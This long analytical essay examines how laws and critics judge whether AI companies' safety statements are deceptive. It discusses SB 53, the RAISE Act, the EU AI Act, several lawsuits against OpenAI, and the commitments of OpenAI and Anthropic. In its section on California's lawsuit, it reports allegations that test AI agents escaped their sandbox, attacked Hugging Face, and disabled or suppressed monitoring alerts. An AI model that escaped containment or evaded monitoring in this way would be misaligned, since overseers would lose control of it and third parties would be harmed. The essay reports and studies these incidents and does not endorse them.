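The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains the most direct rule on safety statements. The law, which took effect in January 2026, bars "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models or how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

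A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow that framework. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is doing so.

These prohibitions don't depend on what the developer believed, so on their own they would match the effect view. But the bill makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

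The exception covers a developer's statement only if the developer honestly believed it (good faith) and was careful enough in making it (reasonableness). Honest belief was enough to clear the tramway directors in *Derry v Peek*. Under a rule like California's, their claim about steam power would also have had to be reasonable.

Good evidence is not enough either if the speaker does not believe the claim. Suppose an executive reads a thorough report concluding that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. She privately thinks the testers are wrong but announces their conclusion as her own, and it turns out to be false. A careful person might have said the same thing on that evidence, but she did not say it in good faith.

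The combined test is stricter than the knowledge view because it covers negligence, and more lenient than the effect view because it excuses a mistake that a careful person could have made. It would not excuse someone like the hospital clerk who copied last year's waiting time. A developer can therefore break this rule through negligence, without deceiving anyone in the sense that deserves blame for deceit.

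The act does not specify whose good faith counts. In Case C the press officer believed her post and the engineer knew better. A court could accept that the post was honest and then consider whether it was reasonable to publish it without checking with the test team. In Case D it could look at how the company checks its claims, instead of adding together what two engineers knew. The requirement of care thus does some of the work for which lawyers have used collective knowledge. In Case E the exception should cover the post when it first appears, but the text leaves open whether a developer that keeps an old page online is still making the statement. (All this supposes that the forty tests concerned catastrophic risks and not, say, rude answers.)

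Another part of SB 53 makes it harder for senior people to stay ignorant. A large developer must let employees who work on the most serious risks report dangers anonymously, and it must normally share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive who receives such a report and then tells the public the opposite will find it hard to claim good faith.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers.

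### New York, the European Union and consumer law

New York's legislature required a different state of mind in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the safety documents it required. The word "knowingly" puts it close to the knowledge view. It would cover a press officer who expected readers to get the wrong idea, like the one in Case B, but not a sincere one, however careless. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 much more closely.

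Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for "intentionally or negligently" supplying the Commission with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can therefore be fined for a careless answer, but not for an error that even a careful company would have made. This clause does not cover a misleading post on the provider's own website.

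In a 2023 case about data-protection fines against the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can break the rules intentionally or negligently even if its management took no part in the violation and did not know about it. The authority also does not need to attribute the violation to an identified person first. If the court reads Article 101 the same way, the Commission will not have to find out which employee knew that an answer was misleading.

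The American lawsuits mostly rely on older, more general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits misleading advertising and "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The California Supreme Court explained in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) that a practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and nobody has to prove that the business knew its claim was false. California's separate false advertising law covers statements that the advertiser knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were untrue or misleading.

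Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act prohibits deceptive acts in trade without mentioning intent. To collect a civil penalty, the state must show that the violation was "willful", but the act defines this to include cases where the business should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so negligence can be enough.

| Rule | Conduct covered | State of mind required | Nearest view |
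|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management or, for large developers, their own frameworks | None, but the rule exempts statements that are both honest and reasonable | Effect view, with an excuse for honest and careful speakers |
| New York's RAISE Act, before its amendment | False or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about required safety documents | Knowledge | Knowledge view |
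| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the Commission | Intention or negligence | Between the knowledge and effect views |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Business practices likely to deceive the public | None | Effect view |
| California's false advertising law | Untrue or misleading advertising | Knowledge or negligence | Between the knowledge and effect views |
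| Florida's trade practices act | Deceptive acts in trade | None for a violation; knowledge or negligence for a civil penalty | Effect view |

None of these rules requires proof that anybody wanted to mislead. Legislators seem to have cared more about whether people can rely on what a company publishes than about whether the company is deceitful.

### Whether such rules make companies say less

A developer that says nothing about catastrophic risk cannot make a misleading statement about it. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the act, disagreed about whether the penalty gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. One said companies already have reasons to avoid it, and another said those reasons could still get stronger. One commenter thought that penalising bad-faith statements does more good than harm if developers are also required to say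 enough about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 probably does require.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. A developer therefore cannot lawfully avoid the rule on misleading statements by staying silent about a new model's assessments.

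The worry is more convincing for voluntary statements. Suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to publish her estimate of the chance that her company's models will cause a disaster. The exception should protect an honest estimate that she can give reasons for. But a cautious lawyer may still suggest "We take catastrophic risk extremely seriously" instead, because no court is likely to find that sentence materially false. The public would then get fewer claims that anyone could check.

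A rule that required knowledge, like New York's original one, would worry honest speakers less, because they would not have to predict what a court will consider reasonable. But it would not cover a developer that publishes reassuring claims without checking them. Since the public cannot run a developer's tests, California's choice to require some care seems justified, even if it makes some executives more guarded in interviews.

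### A claim of compliance with an ambiguous promise

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which describes the safeguards OpenAI will use at different levels of risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

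OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think the model had this ability. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws.

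Critics disputed the reading and the finding about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since one of its less advanced models had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability. It had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

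Under SB 53, breaking a developer's own framework and misleading people about whether the developer has followed it are separate violations. The exception for honest and reasonable statements applies only to the second. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI could be liable for leaving them out even though it had honestly and reasonably claimed to comply.

On the personal-intent view, OpenAI deceived people about its compliance only if someone responsible for the claim believed the company had broken its promise and wanted people to think it had kept it. A sincere misreading would not be deception. The framework drafters' notes would help, especially if they show how OpenAI understood the sentence before any model had reached the high category. The group-intent view would also require evidence about other ambiguous commitments. If OpenAI always concluded, shortly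 before a release, that its framework required less than people had thought, the pattern would be hard to explain as poor drafting.

On the knowledge view, what the company expected its audience to think matters more than which reading is correct. If OpenAI knew that most readers took the framework to promise these safeguards for every model in the high category, it could not excuse a bare statement of compliance by pointing to a private interpretation. But OpenAI published the condition about autonomy in its safety report, which suggests it was not trying to hide its interpretation. Many people probably saw only the short assurance, though, and OpenAI could have repeated the condition there.

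The effect view is the least favourable to OpenAI, because one reasonable but false reading is enough for deception under the FTC's test. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous, so it can hardly say that its critics' reading was unreasonable. But then the misleading statement may have been the framework itself, which led some readers to expect safeguards that OpenAI did not think it had promised. On this view, clarifying the framework corrects a misleading statement, but too late for people who had already relied on the critics' reading.

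The timing of the explanation also matters under SB 53. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, this duty did not apply. If the report changed the commitment, a sentence in a document about one model was probably not enough to meet the duty. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law basically requires developers to adopt a safety plan of their choice and communicate honestly about it, "changing it as needed". OpenAI could easily have rewritten the sentence in its framework before the release. Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office about the dispute, but it would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

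### What California says OpenAI promised and knew

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The nuisance claim concerns the danger that the testing created, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had made no statements about safety. The Unfair Competition Law claim is partly about misleading statements.

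According to the state, OpenAI had assured its users and the public that:

- it carried out its experimental testing under strict control and with constant oversight;
- it used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in secure environments, or "sandboxes", strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing real damage.

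The precise wording of each assurance will matter in court, because a company that says it tests models in a secure environment has promised less than one that says no model can escape it.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and was "well aware" that its models behave unpredictably and can act destructively and deceptively. He also alleges that when it experimented with new models, it deliberately left out or removed the protections its public models have. In the weeks before the attack, he says, there were signs that agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

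Other allegations concern OpenAI's later disclosures. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

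Much of this concerns how dangerous the models were, and a company could know that without knowing that its assurances were false. A zoo that tells visitors its tiger enclosure is secure knows that tigers are dangerous, but it deceives them only if it also knows, or at least suspects, that the fence is faulty. OpenAI's public warnings about cyberattacks slightly help its defence, since a company that keeps announcing a danger is not hiding it. But they also make it harder for OpenAI to say that it had no reason to check its safeguards.

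The complaint's opening allegation is similarly ambiguous. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public "by knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards. "Knowingly" describes how OpenAI developed the models, not how it spoke about them. If the allegation means that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, then anyone there who knew this and still told the public otherwise was deceiving people. But it could also mean that OpenAI knew what it was building and that the safeguards were, in the state's opinion, inadequate. In that case, everyone at OpenAI could have believed the assurances.

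The state comes closer to accusing OpenAI of dishonesty when it alleges that the company kept testing "even in the face of evidence" that its safeguards could not contain the models. Someone who had seen such evidence and still gave the assurances would at least have been reckless. The company's later discoveries are weaker evidence about its earlier statements. Each of the 80 losses of control is relevant to an assurance only if someone connected with that assurance knew about the incident when OpenAI made or repeated the statement.

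International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 incidents are cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. In his statement to the press, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which a reasonable reader might well take to mean that there had been 79 others like it.

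### "Ignored or missed"

The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs in the weeks before the attack. A company can ignore a sign only if somebody there noticed it, but it can miss one because nobody looked or because the person who looked did not understand what it meant.

On the effect view, it does not matter whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. Readers who had heard about constant oversight would not have expected agents to be loose for weeks without anyone acting on the signs. If the signs were there, the assurance seems to have misled those readers either way. California's Unfair Competition Law works the same way, so the state can allege both possibilities now and establish from the evidence later which is true.

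The difference matters much more on the knowledge view. If OpenAI missed the signs, the people who gave the assurances may have been sincere. If it ignored them, it still matters who did so and what role that person had in the company's public statements. An engineer who dismissed an alert and never thought about the website is much like the silent engineer in Case C. Timing also matters, because an alert that arrived in July can't make an assurance given in May dishonest. An old assurance that stayed online would raise the same question as the forgotten web page in Case E.

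On this view, an executive who promised constant oversight while knowing that nobody read the alerts at weekends would be at fault even if OpenAI only missed the signs.

Under the personal-intent view, showing that OpenAI "ignored" warnings is not nearly enough to prove deceit. People ignore alarms because most are false, or because stopping a test would delay them by a week. The state would have to find somebody who withheld the warnings so that the public would keep believing the sandbox was secure. Under the group-intent view, the relevant evidence is which alerts the company acted on. If OpenAI reacted within minutes when an agent wasted expensive computing time, but left alerts about escapes unanswered, its neglect would look less like an accident. Bonta blames an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Such a culture could lead a company to neglect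 its sandbox, but haste alone doesn't show that the company wanted the public to think the sandbox was secure.

A week after filing the complaint, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. This wording is less careful than the complaint's because it drops the possibility that the company failed to notice the red flags.

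State of mind may still affect what OpenAI has to pay. The state is asking the court to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. California courts can consider how wilful the misconduct was when they set penalties under this law, so OpenAI could face a larger penalty if it ignored the signs than if it missed them.

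### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He wrote that since the incident, the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolated testing environments.

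Other developers have the same problem, which may be relevant to the nuisance claim but does not show that OpenAI's assurances were true. It could still help OpenAI if AI companies had been saying openly that nobody knows how to contain these models reliably, because a reasonable reader might then have taken "secure" to mean only that a company was doing its best. That argument would be easier to make about specialists than about ordinary ChatGPT users.

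The later reports show that OpenAI was willing to disclose a good deal once the attack was known, but they are little evidence of whether its earlier statements were sincere. The two sides also disagree about how open the company has been with the state. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that Pusateri denied OpenAI had stonewalled. He said that it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. In response, the state points to the June intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal.

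All these allegations are untested. On 17 November, the day after California sued, International Business Times UK reported that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### The other lawsuits and the federal investigation

Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and its accusations depend much more openly on what people knew. Fortune (2026) reported that the state accuses the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT and marketing it aggressively while concealing serious risks. *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (University of Auckland, 2026) identifies Altman's knowledge as one of six elements of the case. According to Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, OpenAI's own documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes, but Altman overruled the safety staff.

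Florida does not have to prove any of this to show that OpenAI's marketing was deceptive under its trade practices act, and negligence would be enough for a civil penalty. Altman's state of mind matters more for the claim against him personally, in which the Florida Attorney General accuses him of "reckless and willful conduct". In FTC cases, courts usually make an executive pay for his company's deception only if he knew about it, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or deliberately avoided finding out. Florida's act requires its courts to give such federal decisions great weight. A common-law fraud claim would also require knowledge or something close to it.

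If Florida can prove its account, it will have shown that Altman both received the warnings and had authority over what the company told the public. There is no such named person in the opening allegations of California's complaint. But Altman may have overruled his staff because he thought they were wrong. In that case he was not saying something he disbelieved, although dismissing the people whose job was to know may have been reckless.

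The complaint reflects how little an outsider can see. Florida bases its allegations about the defendants' public statements on "personal knowledge" and all its other allegations on "information and belief".

Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Texas also sued that month. According to the Associated Press, at least eight states allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. The states also say that the chatbots pretend to be compassionate. That complaint is about how the product talks to users, and it would stand even if everything OpenAI had published about safety were accurate. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

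An ordinary consumer-protection claim of this sort does not require proof of intent, but some specific claims can. Texas law, for instance, generally bans false, misleading or deceptive acts. It also has a narrower provision on failing to disclose information, which applies only if the seller knew the information and withheld it to get the consumer to buy. A state may therefore have to prove more when it accuses a company of hiding its test results than when it accuses the company of making a misleading claim about them.

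Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but they must first show they have lost money or property. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies.

The FTC is investigating the whole industry. Myrow describes the investigation as a response to the Hugging Face attack, though Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The FTC can subpoena internal documents and testimony before it accuses anyone, so it may learn more about what people knew than its test for deception requires. Such investigations can take years. Fifteen states besides California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records about Hugging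 Face.

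## What an outsider can infer about intent

Unlike a state attorney general, who can demand a company's emails, most people deciding whether to believe a company see only what it published, what turned out to be true, and what it did next. The people behind a misleading claim may have set out to deceive, but they may also have been careless, not known the truth, or meant what they said and later changed their minds.

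A single flattering error fits all of these explanations. To choose between them, one has to ask how likely the error would be if each were true. Dishonest and tired press officers both produce flattering errors, so an error is evidence of deceit only to the extent that deceit makes it more likely than tiredness does.

### Eight errors in the firm's favour

Suppose a firm made eight errors in its public statements over two years, and all eight made its products look better than they were. If the errors were random, like typing mistakes, each would have been as likely to hurt the firm as to help it.

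Careless checking can also favour the firm. Staff search for a mistake when a result looks bad, but publish it when it looks good. As a result, perhaps 80% of the errors that survive favour the firm, even though nobody intends to deceive. If someone is adding errors deliberately, the share will be higher, say 95%. It won't reach 100%, because even a dishonest firm makes some accidental errors.

| Explanation | Chance that one error favours the firm | Chance that all eight do |
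|---|---|---|
| Random error | 0.5 | 0.5⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.004 |
| Self-serving carelessness | 0.8 | 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 |
| Deliberate deceit | 0.95 | 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 |

The pattern therefore favours deceit over chance by about 170 to 1, but over self-serving carelessness by only about 4 to 1, so it does not prove deceit.

How much this should change someone's view depends on what they thought before. Suppose a customer had put the chance of random error at 60%, self-serving carelessness at 35% and deceit at 5%. Multiplying each figure by the matching chance in the last column, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives about 2% for random error, 62% for carelessness and 35% for deceit. She should be much more suspicious of the firm than she was, but carelessness is still more likely than deceit.

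Each further error in the firm's favour would strengthen the case for deceit only slightly, multiplying the odds of deceit over carelessness by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. An error that hurt the firm would matter much more. An error has a 5% chance of hurting the firm if the firm is deceitful and a 20% chance if it is careless, so one such error divides the odds by four and roughly cancels the effect of the other eight. Anyone about to accuse a firm of deceit should therefore look first for mistakes that cost it money.

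The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If all eight came from one wrong figure that people kept copying from an old brochure, they count as one error, and the odds of deceit over chance are about 2 to 1.

A bigger problem is that the critic may have picked the eight errors because they favoured the firm. Suppose the firm made sixteen errors and the critic listed only eight that favoured it. Even if the errors were random, there is about a 60% chance that at least eight of the sixteen would favour the firm, so the critic could have drawn up a similar list about most honest firms. The odds of deceit over chance, which were 170 to 1, then fall to less than 2 to 1. The critic need not be dishonest, since someone angry with a company notices and remembers the errors that suggest deceit. The remedy is to choose the statements before checking them, for example every safety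 claim in a year's announcements, and to count errors in both directions.

### Documents, approvals, warnings and corrections

Because a one-sided pattern separates deceit from carelessness so poorly, other evidence usually has to do most of the work.

The best evidence of intent to deceive is a document, written before the statement, in which the person who made the statement admits that it is false. Few liars put this in writing, so failing to find such a document is only weak evidence of honesty. Finding one is strong evidence of deceit, because such documents are far rarer when people are honest.

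Knowing who approved the text narrows down whose state of mind to ask about. A signature shows that someone had the authority and the opportunity to notice a problem, but busy people sign things they have not read. It is stronger evidence of knowledge if the document was short or the signer had worked on it. An edited draft would be better still. If somebody at the developer in the five cases crossed out "passed 38 of 40 tests at the first attempt" and wrote "passed all our safety tests", it would be hard to believe that they did not know about the other two.

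If a specific warning reached someone who could change the text before publication, the organisation can't claim that nobody had thought of the problem. That doesn't show that the person believed the warning. An ignored warning is weaker evidence in a press office that gets objections to every draft, most of them groundless, than in one that rarely gets any.

How a company responds when someone points out the error is also evidence of intent, even though resistance to correction is a poor definition of deceit. A prompt correction is more reassuring if the company then looks for similar errors that nobody has complained about, and if its account of how the mistake happened is consistent with documents that come out later.

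### Promises and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

These signs are harder to use when the statement was a promise, because people can break a promise they made sincerely. A man who promises in January to help a friend move house in June, and then gets a job abroad in April, has let his friend down without deceiving him. If he had already accepted the job when he made the promise, he deceived his friend.

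Under California law, too, a promise implies that the speaker intends to keep it, so someone who promises without that intention misrepresents his own state of mind, which can be fraud. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers applied this rule to Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit structure, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman, another founder, gave a similar assurance. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property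 into it. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had reassured him while secretly planning the change.

Lawyers seldom find evidence as direct as Brockman's private notes. In November 2017 he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. He also wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him.

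These notes can be read as a confession, or as Brockman reminding himself not to make a promise he might break. He wrote them weeks after the September assurances, so they are weaker evidence of what he intended then than of what he meant by his later statements to Musk. In January 2018, for example, he said that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit". He could honestly promise to try while expecting to fail, but not while planning to do the opposite. Because the notes are Brockman's, they are much weaker evidence of what Altman intended.

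OpenAI argued that the assurances were not misrepresentations of fact and that Musk had not relied on them, since he testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, which suggests that Altman was not keeping the plan secret. But Musk had left the board by then, and the judge saw no evidence that Altman told him how high the cap on investors' profits was or how much the nonprofit was handing over.

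Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as showing an intent to deceive, and she let the fraud claim go to trial, but no jury considered it. *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial in April, saying he wanted to "streamline the case". By then he was no longer seeking damages for himself, and the judge had ruled that he therefore could not get punitive damages either. This left his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

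Those claims failed because he brought them too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury reached that conclusion on 18 May after two hours, and that the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, depending on the claim.

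Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. That finding doesn't settle whether OpenAI deceived him, since he could have sued too late whether or not the assurances were sincere. The verdict therefore supports neither side's account of the case. Musk, who promised to appeal, wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, while OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, described the lawsuit as an after-the-fact contrivance. An outsider who wants to know whether the assurances were honest has to go back to the notes.

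### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's leaders face a similar charge, but nobody has published comparable notes from the company. In November 2025 a critic wrote online that they had given at least two early investors, and many other people, the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It would build powerful models for safety research, on this understanding, but release them only after a competitor had released something as good. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as more capable than its rivals' models. Some employees later said that holding back had been the company's strategy for a time but never a commitment.

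Another participant in the debate listed possible explanations. The investors might have read too much into what they heard, or Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might have expressed himself badly. He might have meant what he said and then changed his mind. He might have chosen vague words to reassure the investors without committing himself. He might also have lied or fooled himself.

Several people came away with the same impression, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, though they may have discussed it with each other. Anthropic's first public models, released before 2024, were weaker than OpenAI's best. This is consistent with a sincere policy, but also with a company that couldn't yet build anything better. If the policy was sincere and Anthropic dropped it, its leaders should have told the people who had relied on it. Not telling them would leave them with an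 outdated belief, but it would not show that the original assurance was dishonest.

The same question applies to Anthropic's written pledge to pause, though its wording is less in doubt. Anthropic had said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

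Defenders say that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, and that a gap between an old statement and a new one is not by itself evidence of deceit. A company might sincerely promise to pause and later conclude that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic made this change in a published policy, where anyone could compare the versions. Its critic had accused it of weakening earlier versions without drawing attention to what it removed, which would look worse than an open change.

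Critics can answer that competition was easy to foresee, and that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind. If the leaders had always meant to drop the pledge as soon as keeping it would hurt the company, they misled readers about their intentions from the start. The new exception can't show whether they did, because a sincere leader who changed his mind and an insincere one who never meant to pause might both have written it in 2026. Internal discussions from when the pledge was made would be much better evidence, particularly if they covered what Anthropic would do when a competitor caught up.

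A reader of the 2025 critique objected that its author was trying to lower trust in Anthropic rather than work out what had happened. The critique's list of broken commitments does have the selection problem, since it doesn't show how many the company kept. Another reader replied that intent was irrelevant because what matters is whether to expect a company to keep its promises when it has a reason to break them. That seems right for someone deciding whether to rely on the next pledge. A company that makes promises sincerely and abandons them under pressure is about as unreliable as one that never meant them. But unreliability is a different accusation from deceit and needs less evidence.

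### OpenAI's exit agreements

The dispute about OpenAI's non-disparagement terms concerns a claim of ignorance. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in any document. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

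Days later Vox published leaked documents that made this harder to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a termination letter that told employees with vested units they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. Business Insider reported that Altman himself had signed incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, that gave the company broad powers over employees' equity. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know.

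The chief executive's signature on the incorporation papers suggests that he was lying, but only weakly. A chief executive will sign his company's incorporation papers whether or not he has read every clause, so he would have been nearly as likely to sign if he was telling the truth. The signature would be stronger evidence if the clause was prominent or he had asked for it. The letter is better evidence because its threat is so plain, but it is evidence about Kwon.

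In a message to employees that Vox obtained, Kwon wrote that the provision had existed since 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". So some people at OpenAI understood the problem weeks before Piper's first article. If they told Altman at the time, his statement was false on any ordinary reading, but if they did not, it may have been true when he made it. Kwon's wording is slightly vague, because "this" could refer to the existence of the clause or to the way staff were using it against departing employees.

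Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). OpenAI did not comment directly on the filing's allegations about Altman. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he said that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose money if Musk won. His motives are therefore mixed, and the weight of his accusation depends mostly on what he saw or heard himself.

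Soon after the terms became public, Altman said OpenAI would drop the clause from its exit paperwork, and the company said it was contacting former employees to release them from their obligations. An honest, embarrassed executive would do this, but a dishonest one would also have had good reason to, since the clause had become indefensible. The response repaired much of the harm but did not show what Altman had known.

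OpenAI clearly used a threat that its leaders later disowned, and at least one senior executive had signed a letter containing it. Whether Altman lied about what he knew is much less certain. An email from before May 2024 explaining the clause to him could settle the question.

### The protest over the Pentagon

Organisations that criticise AI companies also publish misleading claims. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from the usage policy for its public services, and a week later *Time* reported that the company would take the Pentagon as a client. Activists announced a protest for 12 February under the slogan "Stop working with the Pentagon!" They did not mention that the policy still prohibited using the models to develop weapons, or that the work consisted of cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans.

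A critic within the effective altruism movement complained online that the corrected announcement was deceptive. Every sentence in it might be true, he argued, but readers would conclude that OpenAI was helping to fight wars. Some people had apparently come to the protest for that reason, and one person he knew lost interest in going after hearing the details. His proposed test for organisers was that people should become more likely to attend as they learn more. This resembles the earlier question of whether a plan would still work if the audience knew the facts.

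At the end of January the critic had privately warned one of the organisers that the phrase about taking the Pentagon as a client sounded like help with military offensives, and that people without the context might be misled. The organiser kept the phrase. She did correct another error, the statement in an early version of the announcement that OpenAI had changed its "charter", the document that sets out its mission.

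She replied that it had not occurred to her that people would assume the work involved combat or weapons. She had thought about the subject for so long that she no longer saw how a newcomer would read the announcement. The people who checked her draft knew the subject equally well and did not object. She had said elsewhere that the ban on weapons remained.

The warning makes her explanation harder to accept, because somebody had described this very misreading to her. But he allowed that he might have misread the English, and she may have thought he was being oversensitive. If so, she was careless about a risk she had been told about. If she agreed with him and kept the wording because it would bring more people, she deceived them. The correction about the charter fits both possibilities, because it shows only that she was willing to fix a plain factual mistake.

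Much of the argument was about the word "deceptive". One reader found the announcement significantly misleading, but suggested using "misleading" instead because "deceptive" would be a judgement about its author's state of mind. The critic answered that he was accusing the community as a whole, which had the knowledge to avoid the false impression even if no single member intended it. This argument relies on collective knowledge, and it is no more convincing here than it was for companies. Others pointed out that readers would take "deceptive" as an attack on the organiser's character, whatever the critic meant by it.

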